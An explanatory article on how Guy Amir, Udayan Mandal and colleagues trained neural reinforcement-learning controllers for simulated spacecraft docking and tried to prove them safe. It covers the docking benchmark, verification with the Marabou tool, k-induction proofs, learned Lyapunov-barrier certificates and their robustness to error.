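# Guy Amir and colleagues on training and verifying neural controllers for spacecraft docking

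## The docking problem and why simulation does not settle it

Guy Amir is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets its requirements. In 2024 he and a dozen colleagues published two papers about a neural network that steers a simulated spacecraft to dock with another. They trained the network with deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which the network picks actions in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the network to favour actions that score well. The researchers wanted a proof that the resulting controller always completes the docking and never breaks a speed limit on the way. Udayan Mandal of Stanford University is first author of both papers.

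Amir finished his doctorate under Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2024, with a thesis titled "Efficient and Scalable Verification of Safety-Critical Systems". He is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University and has turned to computer networks, which he discussed in a seminar at the Weizmann Institute, *A Semantic Approach to Verifying Programmable Networks* (Amir, 2026). In *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems*, Amir, Barbone and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks whether requests running at the same time always give results they could also have given if run one at a time in some order. The tool returns either a proof that they do or a concrete run in which they don't.

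In their slides for *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) asked how anyone can know that a network trained by deep reinforcement learning (DRL) is safe. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". In the paper itself, Amir and colleagues proved properties of three DRL systems, including Aurora, which decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet.

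The docking papers make much the same case for proof, with more at stake. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024, the training paper), Mandal, Amir and colleagues argue that deep reinforcement learning controllers perform well but their decisions are opaque, and that the usual training methods are heuristic and carry no guarantee. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024, the certificate paper), they add that in some uses a single mistake can cost lives.

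Stanford and the Hebrew University worked on the problem with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force. Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory is a co-author of the training paper, and the team thanks her in the certificate paper for her advice. Funding came from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Stanford's CURIS programme and Center for AI Safety, and a joint programme of the US National Science Foundation and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation. A Clore Israel Foundation scholarship supported Amir.

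### The spacecraft and its rules

The docking task comes from Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*. They built a set of simulated flight tasks because aerospace had no standard ones and many existing training environments had no safety constraints. They intended the tasks for research on neural network verification as well as training. Two of them, Umberto Ravaioli and Hobbs, later co-authored the training paper.

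One spacecraft, the chief, sits at the origin of the coordinate system. The other, the deputy, does the manoeuvring. Four numbers describe its state: its position $(x, y)$ in metres and its velocity $(\dot{x}, \dot{y})$ in metres per second. The controller reads the state and returns two thrusts, $F_x$ and $F_y$, each between −1 and +1 newton. The deputy's mass $m$ is 12 kg. Because both craft are in orbit, the deputy does not move as it would in empty space, and the benchmark uses the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation of motion relative to an orbiting body:

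$$\ddot{x} = 2n\dot{y} + 3n^2x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

Here $n$ = 0.001027 radians per second is the chief's orbital rate, about one orbit every 102 minutes. The orbital terms, those containing $n$, are very small close to the chief. At 5 m away and 0.2 m/s, they add about 0.0004 m/s² to the deputy's acceleration, while full thrust on one axis adds 0.083 m/s². The controller acts at discrete time steps. Because the equations are linear, the state after one step is a linear function of the previous state and the thrust, which makes proofs much easier.

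In the original benchmark, the deputy has docked when it enters a circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. Mandal and colleagues replace the circle with a square 0.7 m on a side, so the goal becomes $|x| \le 0.35$ and $|y| \le 0.35$. The corners of the square are 0.495 m from the centre, just inside the circle, so a deputy that reaches the square has also docked under the original rule.

On the way in, the deputy must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

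$$v \le 0.2 + 2nd$$

Here $v$ is the deputy's speed, the length of the vector $(\dot{x}, \dot{y})$, and $d$ is its distance from the chief, the length of $(x, y)$. At position (3, 4), the distance is 5 m and the speed limit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 5, or about 0.210 m/s. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a variant of the task with a larger docking zone in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They explain that 0.2 m/s is the highest acceptable docking speed, and that the rule keeps the deputy controllable and prevents it from approaching too fast and hitting the chief. They put the cost of building and launching a spacecraft at hundreds of millions of dollars.

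A deputy at rest at (3, 4) exceeds the speed limit after only about two and a half seconds of full thrust along one axis. At close range, the limit rises only slightly with distance, reaching 0.229 m/s at (10, 10).

The formula needs squares and square roots to work out a speed or a distance from its two components, but the program the team uses to verify neural networks does not accept them. It accepts linear constraints and functions made of straight pieces, such as the absolute value and the maximum. Mandal and colleagues therefore approximate the length of a vector by projecting it onto many fixed directions and taking the largest result. This gives a number slightly below the true length, and dividing it by a known factor gives one slightly above. They treat a state as unsafe if the overestimate of its speed exceeds the limit computed from the underestimate of its distance.

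Both errors make the check stricter, so it counts every state that breaks the limit as unsafe, along with a few legal states close to the boundary. An approximation that erred in the other direction could miss a real violation, so a proof based on it would not guarantee that the controller obeys the limit. Using more directions makes the errors smaller. With only four, a deputy moving at a legal 0.15 m/s along the x axis would get an estimated speed of 0.212 m/s, and at (3, 4) it would count as speeding. The team uses 400 directions, for which the overestimate is at most about 0.003 per cent.

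### Two kinds of requirement

The speed limit is a safety property, which requires that the system never reach a bad state, while docking is a liveness property, which requires that it eventually reach a good one. A finite trajectory ending in the forbidden state is enough to show that the deputy broke the speed limit. Showing that it never docks requires an infinite trajectory, because after any finite one the deputy might still dock on the next step.

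A reach-while-avoid task combines the two. It specifies a set of starting states $\mathcal{X}_I$, a set of goal states $\mathcal{X}_G$ and a set of unsafe states $\mathcal{X}_U$ that overlaps neither of the others. A controller solves the task if every trajectory $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ that begins in $\mathcal{X}_I$ satisfies

$$\exists t.\; x_t \in \mathcal{X}_G \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall t.\; x_t \notin \mathcal{X}_U$$

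The important word is "every". Even a small square of starting positions contains infinitely many points.

### Four thousand trials per network

In the certificate paper, Mandal and colleagues first tried simulation. They trained controllers of seven sizes with the benchmark's own learning algorithm and simulated each one 4,000 times. In each run, the deputy began at rest outside the docking region, with both coordinates between −10 and 10 m, and had up to 2,000 steps to dock.

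| Neurons in each hidden layer | Kept to the speed limit (%) | Docked (%) | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100 | 10 | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11 | 100 | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5 | 100 | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100 | 99 | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92 | 100 | 51 |

Docking is evidently easy to learn, since networks with eight or more neurons per layer reach the chief spacecraft in almost every trial. They obey the speed limit less reliably, and their compliance shows no steady trend with size. The 32-neuron network does worst of all, and the largest network does worse than one a third as wide.

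The smallest network's perfect safety score means little, because the network docked in only a tenth of its trials. By the equations above, a deputy that started at rest in this region and never fired its thrusters would drift at no more than about 0.12 m/s, which is slow enough to score 100 per cent too.

The other rows also provide little evidence about the effect of network size. Reinforcement learning results depend on random choices made during training. Hamilton and colleagues argue that results from a single random seed do not represent how an algorithm performs, so they trained ten agents per configuration. The certificate paper gives one figure per architecture with no spread across training runs, so some of the variation between architectures may be due to chance.

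Simulation is enough to show that the networks that scored 5 or 11 per cent are unsafe, because a single violation refutes the claim that violations never happen. It cannot prove safety for the network with two layers of 64, which scored 100 per cent on both counts. If that score means no failures in 4,000 independent trials, the usual statistical bound puts the true failure rate below about 1 in 1,300, with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound applies only to starting points drawn at random in the same way as the trials. There could still be a small patch of starting positions from which the deputy always speeds, and no trial started with the deputy already moving. For docking, a trial can confirm that the deputy docks from one particular start but cannot show that it never will, because a deputy that runs out of steps might have docked later.

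### What a verifier does, and why copying the network fails

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a property holds for every input in a region. The user supplies the network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that its outputs should satisfy. The verifier searches for an input that meets the first condition but violates the second. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. The docking team uses Marabou, which Katz, Clark Barrett of Stanford and others developed. Amir worked on its second version.

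Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and computes $2a + 5b + 1$ and $-4a + b - 2$. Each result passes through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is three times the first ReLU's value minus the second's. For the input (1, 3), the intermediate results are 18 and −3, the ReLUs turn them into 18 and 0, and the output is 54. To check whether the output is always greater than 5, a verifier searches for an input that gives an output of 5 or less. The input (0, −1) does, because the intermediate results are −4 and −3, which the ReLUs turn into zeros, so the output is 0.

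The search is possible because a ReLU has only two modes, "on" (input positive) and "off" (input negative), and is linear in each. Once the verifier fixes the mode of every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and finding a counterexample means solving a set of linear inequalities, which computers do quickly. The toy network has two ReLUs and so four cases. If none of them had contained a counterexample, that would have proved the conjecture for all of the infinitely many inputs, which no number of trials can do.

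Each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases. The docking controller with two layers of 16 has 32 ReLUs and therefore about 4.3 billion cases. Good verifiers can rule out most of them in bulk, but not always. Katz, Barrett and three colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks, which include ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but ReLUs can act as logic gates, so a general method for finding counterexamples could also solve any Boolean satisfiability problem. Every known method for solving those problems can take exponentially long in the worst case.

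All of this concerns a single decision by the controller, and a docking takes many. The obvious remedy is to unroll the system into one very large network, with a copy of the controller for each time step. Each copy's thrust goes through the equations of motion, and the resulting state goes to the next copy. For the 16-neuron controller, which needs 50 steps on average, that means 1,600 ReLUs and a 482-digit number of combinations. Amir and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that such copying can make running time grow exponentially, and Mandal and colleagues judge that even the best current verifiers are unlikely to prove docking this way. The proof would also have to cover the starting state that takes the most steps to dock, and nobody knows in advance how many steps that is.

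A workable proof therefore has to cover only a few steps at a time, starting from an arbitrary state, and still establish something about the whole flight. The initial trained controllers also made this difficult because they often took the deputy to the chief in a spiral, along which the deputy can move away from the chief for a while before getting closer.

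## Retraining the controller and proving progress by induction

In the training paper, Mandal and colleagues first tried to verify a controller with the benchmark's layout, two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Marabou took a long time, and in many starting regions it found counterexamples for every number of steps the team tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest near (0.53, 0.51), about 25 cm from the corner of the docking square. The controller steers the deputy steadily away from the chief and turns it around only many steps later.

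A proof that covers only a few steps at a time could not show progress on the outward leg, so the team retrained the controller to fly more directly. They call this "design for verification" and cite an earlier example, the 2022 framework Trainify, which repeatedly retrains a network to enlarge the set of states that are easy to verify.

### What changed in training

The benchmark starts the deputy up to 150 m from the chief. Mandal and colleagues cut this to 5 m to simplify the problem, and they describe returning to longer distances as ongoing work. To improve the controller's performance near the chief, they also shrank the docking circle used in training from a radius of 0.5 m to 0.25 m. The smaller circle lies well inside the 0.7 m square used as the goal in the proofs, so a controller that learns to reach the circle has some margin.

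The original controller also received the deputy's current speed and the current speed limit as inputs, although both can be calculated from the position and velocity it already received. The team removed them because a controller that can react directly to the speed limit is more likely to learn irregular flight paths. Removing them also means the verifier does not have to handle the square roots in their formulas.

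Removing the two inputs may make the speed limit harder to obey, because the controller then has to work out the limit from its other inputs. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024) trained agents on a three-dimensional version of the docking task with both inputs present. Agents that could choose any thrust within the allowed range broke the speed limit in 0.0 per cent of steps, averaged over the middle half of the trials. All the docking agents had the inputs, so the experiment does not measure how much the inputs helped.

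The reward for getting closer changed the most. In the version that Hamilton and colleagues describe, it depends on an exponential that halves with every 100 m of distance. That suits a flight that starts 100 m or more away, but over the last few metres the exponential hardly changes. Mandal and colleagues replaced it with two exponentials on a much shorter scale:

$$R_t = 2\left(e^{-a_1 d_t} - e^{-a_1 d_{t-1}}\right) + 2\left(e^{-a_2 d_t} - e^{-a_2 d_{t-1}}\right), \qquad a_1 = \frac{\ln 2}{5}, \quad a_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{0.5}$$

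Here $d_t = |x_t| + |y_t|$ is the Manhattan distance, the length of the shortest route that runs only parallel to the axes. At (3, 4) it is 7 m, while the straight-line distance is 5 m. The constants make the first exponential halve every 5 m and the second every 0.5 m. The first rewards progress across the whole training area, and the second adds a large reward for progress near the chief. Along an axis, moving from 5 m to 4 m earns about 0.15, and covering the last metre earns about 1.76. The whole 5 m approach earns 3.0, compared with 0.07 under the formula with the 100 m scale. A step away from the chief loses as much reward as the same step back would earn.

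The team chose the Manhattan distance because Marabou can handle it and because the property they planned to prove uses it. They left the rewards for success, failure, fuel use and the speed limit unchanged.

They also reduced each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced the tanh function in each neuron with a ReLU. Most verification tools support ReLU, which can be split exactly into linear "on" and "off" cases. Tanh is a smooth curve with no linear pieces, so a verifier cannot split it this way. Each step a proof covers adds another copy of the controller, so the smaller layers help more in longer proofs. Twelve copies contain 480 neurons at the new size and 6,144 at the old one.

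The retrained controller flies almost straight to the docking square from the counterexample's starting state. Mandal and colleagues credit the new reward in particular. But they made all the changes together, so the comparison cannot separate the reward's effect from that of the shorter starts or the missing inputs.

### Closer or slower

To prove that something eventually happens, computer scientists usually look for a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. The distance to the chief, the obvious candidate for docking, does not always fall, even under a good controller. A deputy moving outward at 0.2 m/s needs about 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop, and it travels another 24 cm before it does.

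During those seconds the deputy is at least slowing down. Mandal and colleagues therefore try to prove that, $k$ steps after any state, the deputy is either closer or slower by more than a fixed margin $\epsilon$:

$$(|x_k|+|y_k|) - (|x_0|+|y_0|) < -\epsilon \quad \text{or} \quad (|\dot{x}_k|+|\dot{y}_k|) - (|\dot{x}_0|+|\dot{y}_0|) < -\epsilon$$

They measure speed, like distance, by adding the absolute values of the two components instead of taking the Euclidean length. The method is a form of k-induction, which Amir, Schapira and Katz added to their verification tool whiRL in 2021. The proof starts from an arbitrary state, so its result applies again at the state reached after $k$ steps.

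If the property holds at every state, the deputy must at some point move closer to the chief. Suppose the Manhattan distance between them never falls. Then the first alternative is never true, so the second must be, and after some number of steps the summed speed has dropped by more than $\epsilon$. The same argument applies at each new state, so the summed speed drops by more than $\epsilon$ again each time. This cannot continue forever, because a sum of absolute values cannot be negative, so the distance must eventually fall.

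For example, a deputy with velocity (0.2, 0.1) has a summed speed of 0.3 m/s. If the margin is 0.05, six drops of more than 0.05 would take the sum below zero, which is impossible, so the distance must fall at least once within six rounds. If no round takes more than 12 steps, this happens within 72 steps.

### The proofs

The team checked positions with both coordinates between −25 and 25 m and velocities between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s on each axis. They first divided the positions into 25 subregions. In each subregion, Marabou searched for a state from which the deputy is neither closer nor slower after one step. If it found such a state, it searched again with two steps, and so on up to 20. If it reached the time limit of about 1.4 hours for each value of $k$, the team split the subregion further.

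The team ended up with 71 subregions, and Marabou proved the property in all of them. The required $k$ ranged from 1 to 12, with a mean of 5 and a median of 3. The fastest subregion took 0.02 seconds and the slowest 4,296, or about 72 minutes. Half took less than two seconds, but the mean was 194 seconds, for a total of just under four hours. The hard cases were near the docking square, where the team needed more and smaller subregions, while some distant subregions needed no splitting. As a check, the team also simulated flights from random starting points, and the property held on those.

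In training, the controller always started within 5 m of the chief, so the proof shows that it also tends to approach or slow down at much greater distances. The property cannot hold everywhere in the box, because a deputy at rest exactly at the chief's position cannot get any closer or slower. The proofs must therefore exclude at least a small area around that state, which is acceptable because a deputy there has already docked.

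### Why progress is not yet docking

Mandal and colleagues describe their result as the verification of a liveness property. This is accurate, but the property they verified, that the deputy eventually moves closer, is much weaker than the property that it eventually docks. A deputy that moves one centimetre closer and then drifts away would satisfy the verified property. The team acknowledges this and says they would also need to prove that once the deputy has moved closer in one step, it will be closer by more than $\epsilon$ within some number of steps. They left that proof to future work.

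The two properties together would not quite prove that the deputy docks, because neither limits how far it can drift out between approaches. With a margin of 0.1, its distance could go from 10 m to 9.8, then 10.5, 10.3, 11 and 10.8, leaving it further away than it began. Each approach reduces the distance by more than the margin, and the first property also holds if the deputy slows down enough each time it moves outward. A complete proof would have to show that the deputy drifts out by less than it moves in.

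A similar problem arises at the edges of the verified box. The argument that the distance must fall assumes the "closer or slower" property at every state the deputy passes through, but the team proved it only inside the box. A deputy at $x$ = 24.9 m that is moving outward at 0.2 m/s leaves the box even if it brakes at full thrust. One that starts at rest can also leave the box, because it can soon exceed 0.2 m/s on an axis. The property allows both cases because it requires only that the deputy get closer or slow down, not both. Outside the box the property is unproven, so the argument cannot continue.

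The property does not include the speed limit, and the verified box contains states that break it. A deputy moving at 0.2 m/s on both axes has an overall speed of 0.283 m/s, but the limit is only 0.273 m/s even in the farthest corner of the box. The new controller still lost reward for speeding during training, but this does not guarantee that it obeys the limit.

An argument over several steps can also show that a system stays within bounds. In a later paper, *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to assign a number to each state. The number must be zero or less at every starting state. It may rise by no more than a fixed amount per step, and after $k$ steps it must be no higher than it was at the beginning. With $k$ = 3 and a permitted rise of 0.1, a flight that starts at 0 can reach 0.1 and then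 0.2, but must be back at 0 or below on the third step. If every unsafe state has a value above 0.2, the flight never enters one.

Mandal and colleagues' property has no such cap on the rise. In one of Wooding and colleagues' examples, the function they found failed the ordinary test, which allows no rise at any step, so the proof depended on allowing some rises. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) contains a theorem that a system is safe exactly when it has a certificate of this general kind, but finding one for docking could still be hard. The examples that Wooding and colleagues solve have two state variables and no neural controller, and they acknowledge that their method still scales poorly.

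Their certificates also prove only safety. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) applies a related idea to proving that a system reaches its target. It uses a single quantity that may rise at some steps as long as a weighted combination of its values over several future steps is lower than its present value. Because there is only one quantity, a controller cannot meet this condition by alternately improving distance and speed at each other's expense forever.

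### Polar coordinates, tubes and grids

The training paper also describes several failed attempts. Mandal and colleagues say they published these to show how hard the problem is for other methods and to warn other researchers about those methods' weaknesses, and because the same techniques might still work on other systems.

Before they settled on the Manhattan distance, the team tried polar coordinates, which describe the deputy's position by its distance $r$ from the chief and an angle. The "closer or slower" property then becomes much simpler, because the true distance is one of the variables:

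$$r_k - r_0 < -\epsilon \quad \text{or} \quad \dot{r}_k - \dot{r}_0 < -\epsilon$$

Here $\dot{r}$ is the rate at which the distance grows. If it keeps falling, it eventually becomes negative, and the deputy is then approaching. The team managed to train a controller on polar inputs after adjusting the learning rate and the scaling of the inputs. The main obstacle was the equations of motion. The team found no existing polar version of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, so they converted the ordinary ones, and the result was full of sines, cosines and square roots. They used a tool called OVERT to approximate these with linear pieces, but the output was too complex to verify. Switching to polar coordinates makes the distance linear but the motion nonlinear. Using the Manhattan distance in ordinary coordinates allowed the team to keep the motion linear and still measure progress in a form Marabou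 accepts.

They also tried reachability analysis, which follows whole sets of states instead of single flights. The forward version begins with the set of starting states and computes a set containing every state the deputy can reach from it in $k$ steps. It repeats this from each new set until one lies entirely inside the goal. The team could not find a sequence of sets that ended there. Each set has to be simple enough to compute with, so it usually includes some states the deputy cannot reach, and the next set has to allow for those as well. The test is also hard to pass because every flight must be inside a 0.7 m square at the same moment, although some arrive much earlier than others.

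The backward version starts from the goal and looks for a set of states that all lead into it within $k$ steps, then for a set that leads into that one, until the sets cover all the starting states. Any error in computing these sets must leave states out rather than add them, since a state belongs in a set only if it is certain to reach the next one. The team had difficulty making each new set large enough. Researchers have since returned to reachability analysis for docking, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) avoids requiring all states to arrive at the same time by dropping each group of states from the calculation once it has docked.

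In the last attempt, the team divided the state space into cells, covering positions within 10 m and velocities within 1.6 m/s on each axis. They drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the arrows form no loops, none lead out of the grid, and the deputy cannot stay in any cell forever, every flight must eventually reach the goal. Where a velocity component keeps the same sign throughout a cell, the deputy keeps moving in one direction along that axis and has to leave. Where the sign can change, the team made the range of velocities so narrow that the deputy leaves it within a step.

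Marabou still found loops, and it found longer ones when the team divided the cells further. Every cell also had a path out of the grid. In one path, the deputy moves towards the chief for the first three cells, then its y velocity changes sign and it travels outward to the edge.

No real flight follows that path, because an arrow requires only one suitable state in a cell and the next arrow may start from a different one. The cells in this example are about 1.56 m wide, and on the outward leg the deputy's speed along the y axis is at most 0.088 m/s. Crossing a cell at that speed takes about 18 seconds, but the arrows allow the deputy to cross in a single step. Smaller cells reduce the error but don't remove it, and in four dimensions, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 16.

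Mandal and colleagues thought further refinement might eventually make the grid work, but judged it too complex to pursue. They abandoned the grid for neural certificates, which they had been developing at the same time and which they call their most complete verification result.

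## Learning a certificate that proves safe docking

The distance to the chief fails as a ranking function because even a good controller sometimes lets it rise. In the certificate paper, Mandal and colleagues learn a replacement instead of designing one by hand. They train a second neural network, the certificate, which computes a number $V(x)$ for each state $x$, and adjust it together with the controller until $V$ falls at every step of every flight. The proof then requires checking only one step ahead.

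The idea combines two older tools of control theory. A Lyapunov function, which dates from the 1890s, proves that a system reaches its target. Its value keeps falling until the system arrives, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. A barrier function proves safety. It gives every unsafe state a value above some threshold, and a system that starts below the threshold never crosses it. Engineers have mostly designed such functions by hand or restricted them to polynomials. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions, but someone still has to prove that it has the required properties.

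### Three conditions

The certificate has to satisfy three conditions, for some numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\epsilon > 0$. Here $x'$ is the state one step after $x$ under the controller:

$$\text{Start:} \quad V(x) \le \beta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_I$$

$$\text{Decrease:} \quad V(x) - V(x') \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \notin \mathcal{X}_G \text{ with } V(x) \le \beta$$

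$$\text{Unsafe:} \quad V(x) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_U$$

If the deputy starts in $\mathcal{X}_I$, outside the goal, its value is at most $\beta$ by the start condition and at most $\beta - \epsilon$ after one step by the decrease condition. That is still below $\beta$, so the decrease condition applies again unless the deputy has docked. Until it docks, its value after $t$ steps is at most $\beta - t\epsilon$. If $V$ has a minimum, the value cannot keep falling this way forever, so the deputy must reach the goal. Its value never exceeds $\beta$ on the way, and every unsafe state has a value of at least $\alpha$, which is greater than $\beta$, so the deputy never enters an unsafe state.

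A more direct proof of the speed limit would check that every legal state leads to another legal state. The certificate requires this only of states with values up to $\beta$. The proof still holds if the deputy would exceed the limit from a legal state with a value above $\beta$, because no flight from the starting region reaches that state.

The team also counts straying too far from the chief as unsafe. If the deputy starts at rest in the region $[-a, a]$, then $\mathcal{X}_U$ includes every position more than $a + 1$ metres from the chief along either axis. This covers a case the induction proof left out, in which the deputy drifts out of the verified box.

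The proof guarantees safety only until the deputy reaches the goal. The certificate's value need not decrease inside the goal, so a system could leave it and then enter an unsafe state. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) note this about their own continuous-time version of the certificate in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*. This matters less for docking, provided that the two craft latch together on contact.

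### How long "eventually" can be

The proof also gives a time limit. The value starts at $\beta$ or below and loses at least $\epsilon$ per step, so the deputy docks within

$$\frac{\beta - \min V}{\epsilon}$$

steps. Mandal and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$. Assume that the minimum is −10, the value they assign to goal states. The limit is then $11 / 10^{-7}$, or 110 million steps. At one second per step, that is about three and a half years, whereas most of the controllers the team simulated docked in 50 to 60 steps.

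The theorem rules out a deputy that circles forever, but it gives no useful limit on time or fuel. A real flight probably finishes far sooner than the bound, since the value can fall by much more than $\epsilon$ at each step, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

### Filtering

A certificate network that has to learn all three conditions is hard to train. The team therefore fixes the values they already know, a method they call filtering. Simple rules describe the goal and the unsafe region, so a small wrapper around the network checks each state against those rules first. It returns −10 for a goal state and 1.2 for an unsafe one, and runs the network only for other states.

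Since $\alpha$ is 1.00001, every unsafe state now has a value above $\alpha$. The unsafe condition therefore holds automatically, and the team doesn't need to train for it or verify it.

Fixing the goal values makes the decrease condition easier to learn. A network with random initial weights might assign 0.5 to a state just outside the docking square and 0.8 to the state inside it that the deputy enters next. That successful docking would count as a violation during training because the value rose. With the filter, the value falls by 10.5 in the same step, from 0.5 to −10.

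Filtering complicates the verification slightly. Marabou examines the network, not the wrapper, and the network's own outputs on goal and unsafe states are now meaningless. The team therefore rewrites the decrease condition. For every state $x$ that is neither unsafe nor in the goal and has $V(x) \le \beta$, Marabou must show that

$$x' \notin \mathcal{X}_U \quad \text{and} \quad \big( V(x) - V(x') \ge \epsilon \;\text{ or }\; x' \in \mathcal{X}_G \big)$$

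A step into the goal passes the check regardless of the network's output there, and a step into the unsafe region always fails. The proof that the spacecraft reaches the goal still holds, because every step either lowers the value by at least $\epsilon$ or completes the docking.

### Training and checking in turns

The training loss has one term for each of the two remaining conditions:

$$O = c_s \cdot \underset{x \in \mathcal{X}_I}{\text{mean}} \; \text{ReLU}\big(\delta_1 + V(x) - \beta\big) \;+\; c_d \cdot \underset{x \notin \mathcal{X}_U \cup \mathcal{X}_G,\; V(x) \le \beta}{\text{mean}} \; \text{ReLU}\big(\delta_2 + \epsilon + V(x') - V(x)\big)$$

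Both averages are taken over sampled training points. Because of the ReLU, each point adds roughly the amount by which it violates its condition, or nothing if it satisfies it. For example, if the value rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, that point contributes about 0.02 to the second average. The next state depends on the thrust, so training can reduce the second term by changing either the certificate or the controller. Without the first term, the certificate could satisfy the second trivially by giving every state a value above $\beta$.

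The weights are $c_s = 1$ and $c_d = 10$ because the decrease condition is much harder to satisfy. The small constants $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ make training stricter than the proof. With the team's settings, $\delta_2 + \epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, so training requires a decrease a thousand times as large as the one Marabou has to verify.

A loss of zero shows only that the sampled points satisfy the conditions. To cover all the others, the team uses a counterexample-guided loop:

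1. They train an initial controller by reinforcement learning. It is the small retrained network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.
2. They train the controller and the certificate together until the loss is zero. The certificate has two hidden layers of 30 neurons.
3. Marabou searches for a state that violates the start condition or the rewritten decrease condition.
4. If it finds one, the team samples points around that state, adds them to the training data and returns to step 2 with a much lower learning rate. Using a cluster of points discourages the networks from correcting one state and leaving its neighbours wrong.
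5. If Marabou proves that no counterexample exists, the controller and certificate are verified.

Each check of the decrease condition involves one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for $x$ and one for $x'$. Together they have 160 ReLUs, not counting those that encode the thrust and speed limits. Unrolling the controller over 50 steps would require 2,000 ReLUs, whereas the size of the certificate check doesn't depend on the length of the flight.

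The loop may never finish, because each round of retraining can create new violations elsewhere. The team chose the network sizes by experiment, looking for the smallest that would let the loop finish in a reasonable time.

### Filtered against unfiltered certificates

Mandal and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by running the loop with and without it on five starting regions. They did five independent runs of each combination, each lasting up to 12 hours.

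| Starting region (m) | Unfiltered runs verified | Filtered runs verified | Mean time of verified filtered runs (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 |
| [−2, 2] | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 |
| [−3, 3] | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 |
| [−4, 4] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| [−5, 5] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |

The only unfiltered run that succeeded took three hours and eight rounds of the loop. Five runs per region is a small sample, but the difference between 12 successes out of 25 with filtering and one without is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average at [−3, 3] looks good only because it excludes the three runs that hit the time limit.

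Success also depended heavily on chance. At [−1, 1], filtered runs took from 25 minutes to two and a half hours and needed two to ten rounds. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no certificate exists.

The unfiltered certificates follow the approach of Edwards and colleagues, who have a public tool for it, Fossil 2.0. The docking team wrote their own implementation instead of running that tool, because their definition of the certificate differs slightly, they use a different verifier, and they wanted to isolate the effect of filtering. The design is sound for measuring that effect, since everything else stays the same. But the experiment never included a competitor's software, so it does not support the paper's broader conclusion that filtered certificates are "strictly better" than competing methods of this type.

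Filtering alone did not get the proof beyond 3 m, and the team needed a chain of certificates to go further.

### When the spacecraft does not move as predicted

All of these proofs assume the equations of motion are exact, but a real thruster may push slightly too hard, and the craft's mass changes as it burns fuel. If the deputy ends up slightly away from the predicted state, the certificate's value there might be higher than the proof allows. The guaranteed decrease is only $10^{-7}$, which leaves almost no room for error.

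Haoze Wu, a co-author of both docking papers, took up this problem with two other researchers. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, strengthen the decrease condition so that it covers every state near the predicted one:

$$V(x) - V(y) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for every } y \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } x'$$

In their experiments, "within $\delta$" means that each of the four state variables may be off by up to $\delta$, and the error may differ at every step. Whatever the errors are, the value still falls by at least $\epsilon$, so by the original argument the deputy still arrives safely.

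The steeper a certificate is, the smaller the error it can tolerate. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. If the value falls by $\epsilon_r$ at the predicted state, an error of $\delta$ in that state can undo at most $L\delta$ of the fall, so the certificate tolerates any error smaller than $\epsilon_r / L$. With $\epsilon_r = 10^{-7}$ and $L = 1$, the guaranteed tolerance is a tenth of a micrometre. Wang and colleagues therefore made the required fall as large as they could, and for docking they reached 0.01. With a minimum of −10, that would also cut the time limit from 110 million steps to 1,100, or about 18 minutes.

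They compared ordinary training with three robust methods:

- Adversarial training searches around each predicted state for the point with the highest value and trains against it. The search may miss the true worst case.
- The neighbourhood method adds $L\delta$ to the fall that training requires.
- Lipschitz regularisation penalises the network whenever an upper bound on $L$, calculated from its weights, exceeds a chosen limit.

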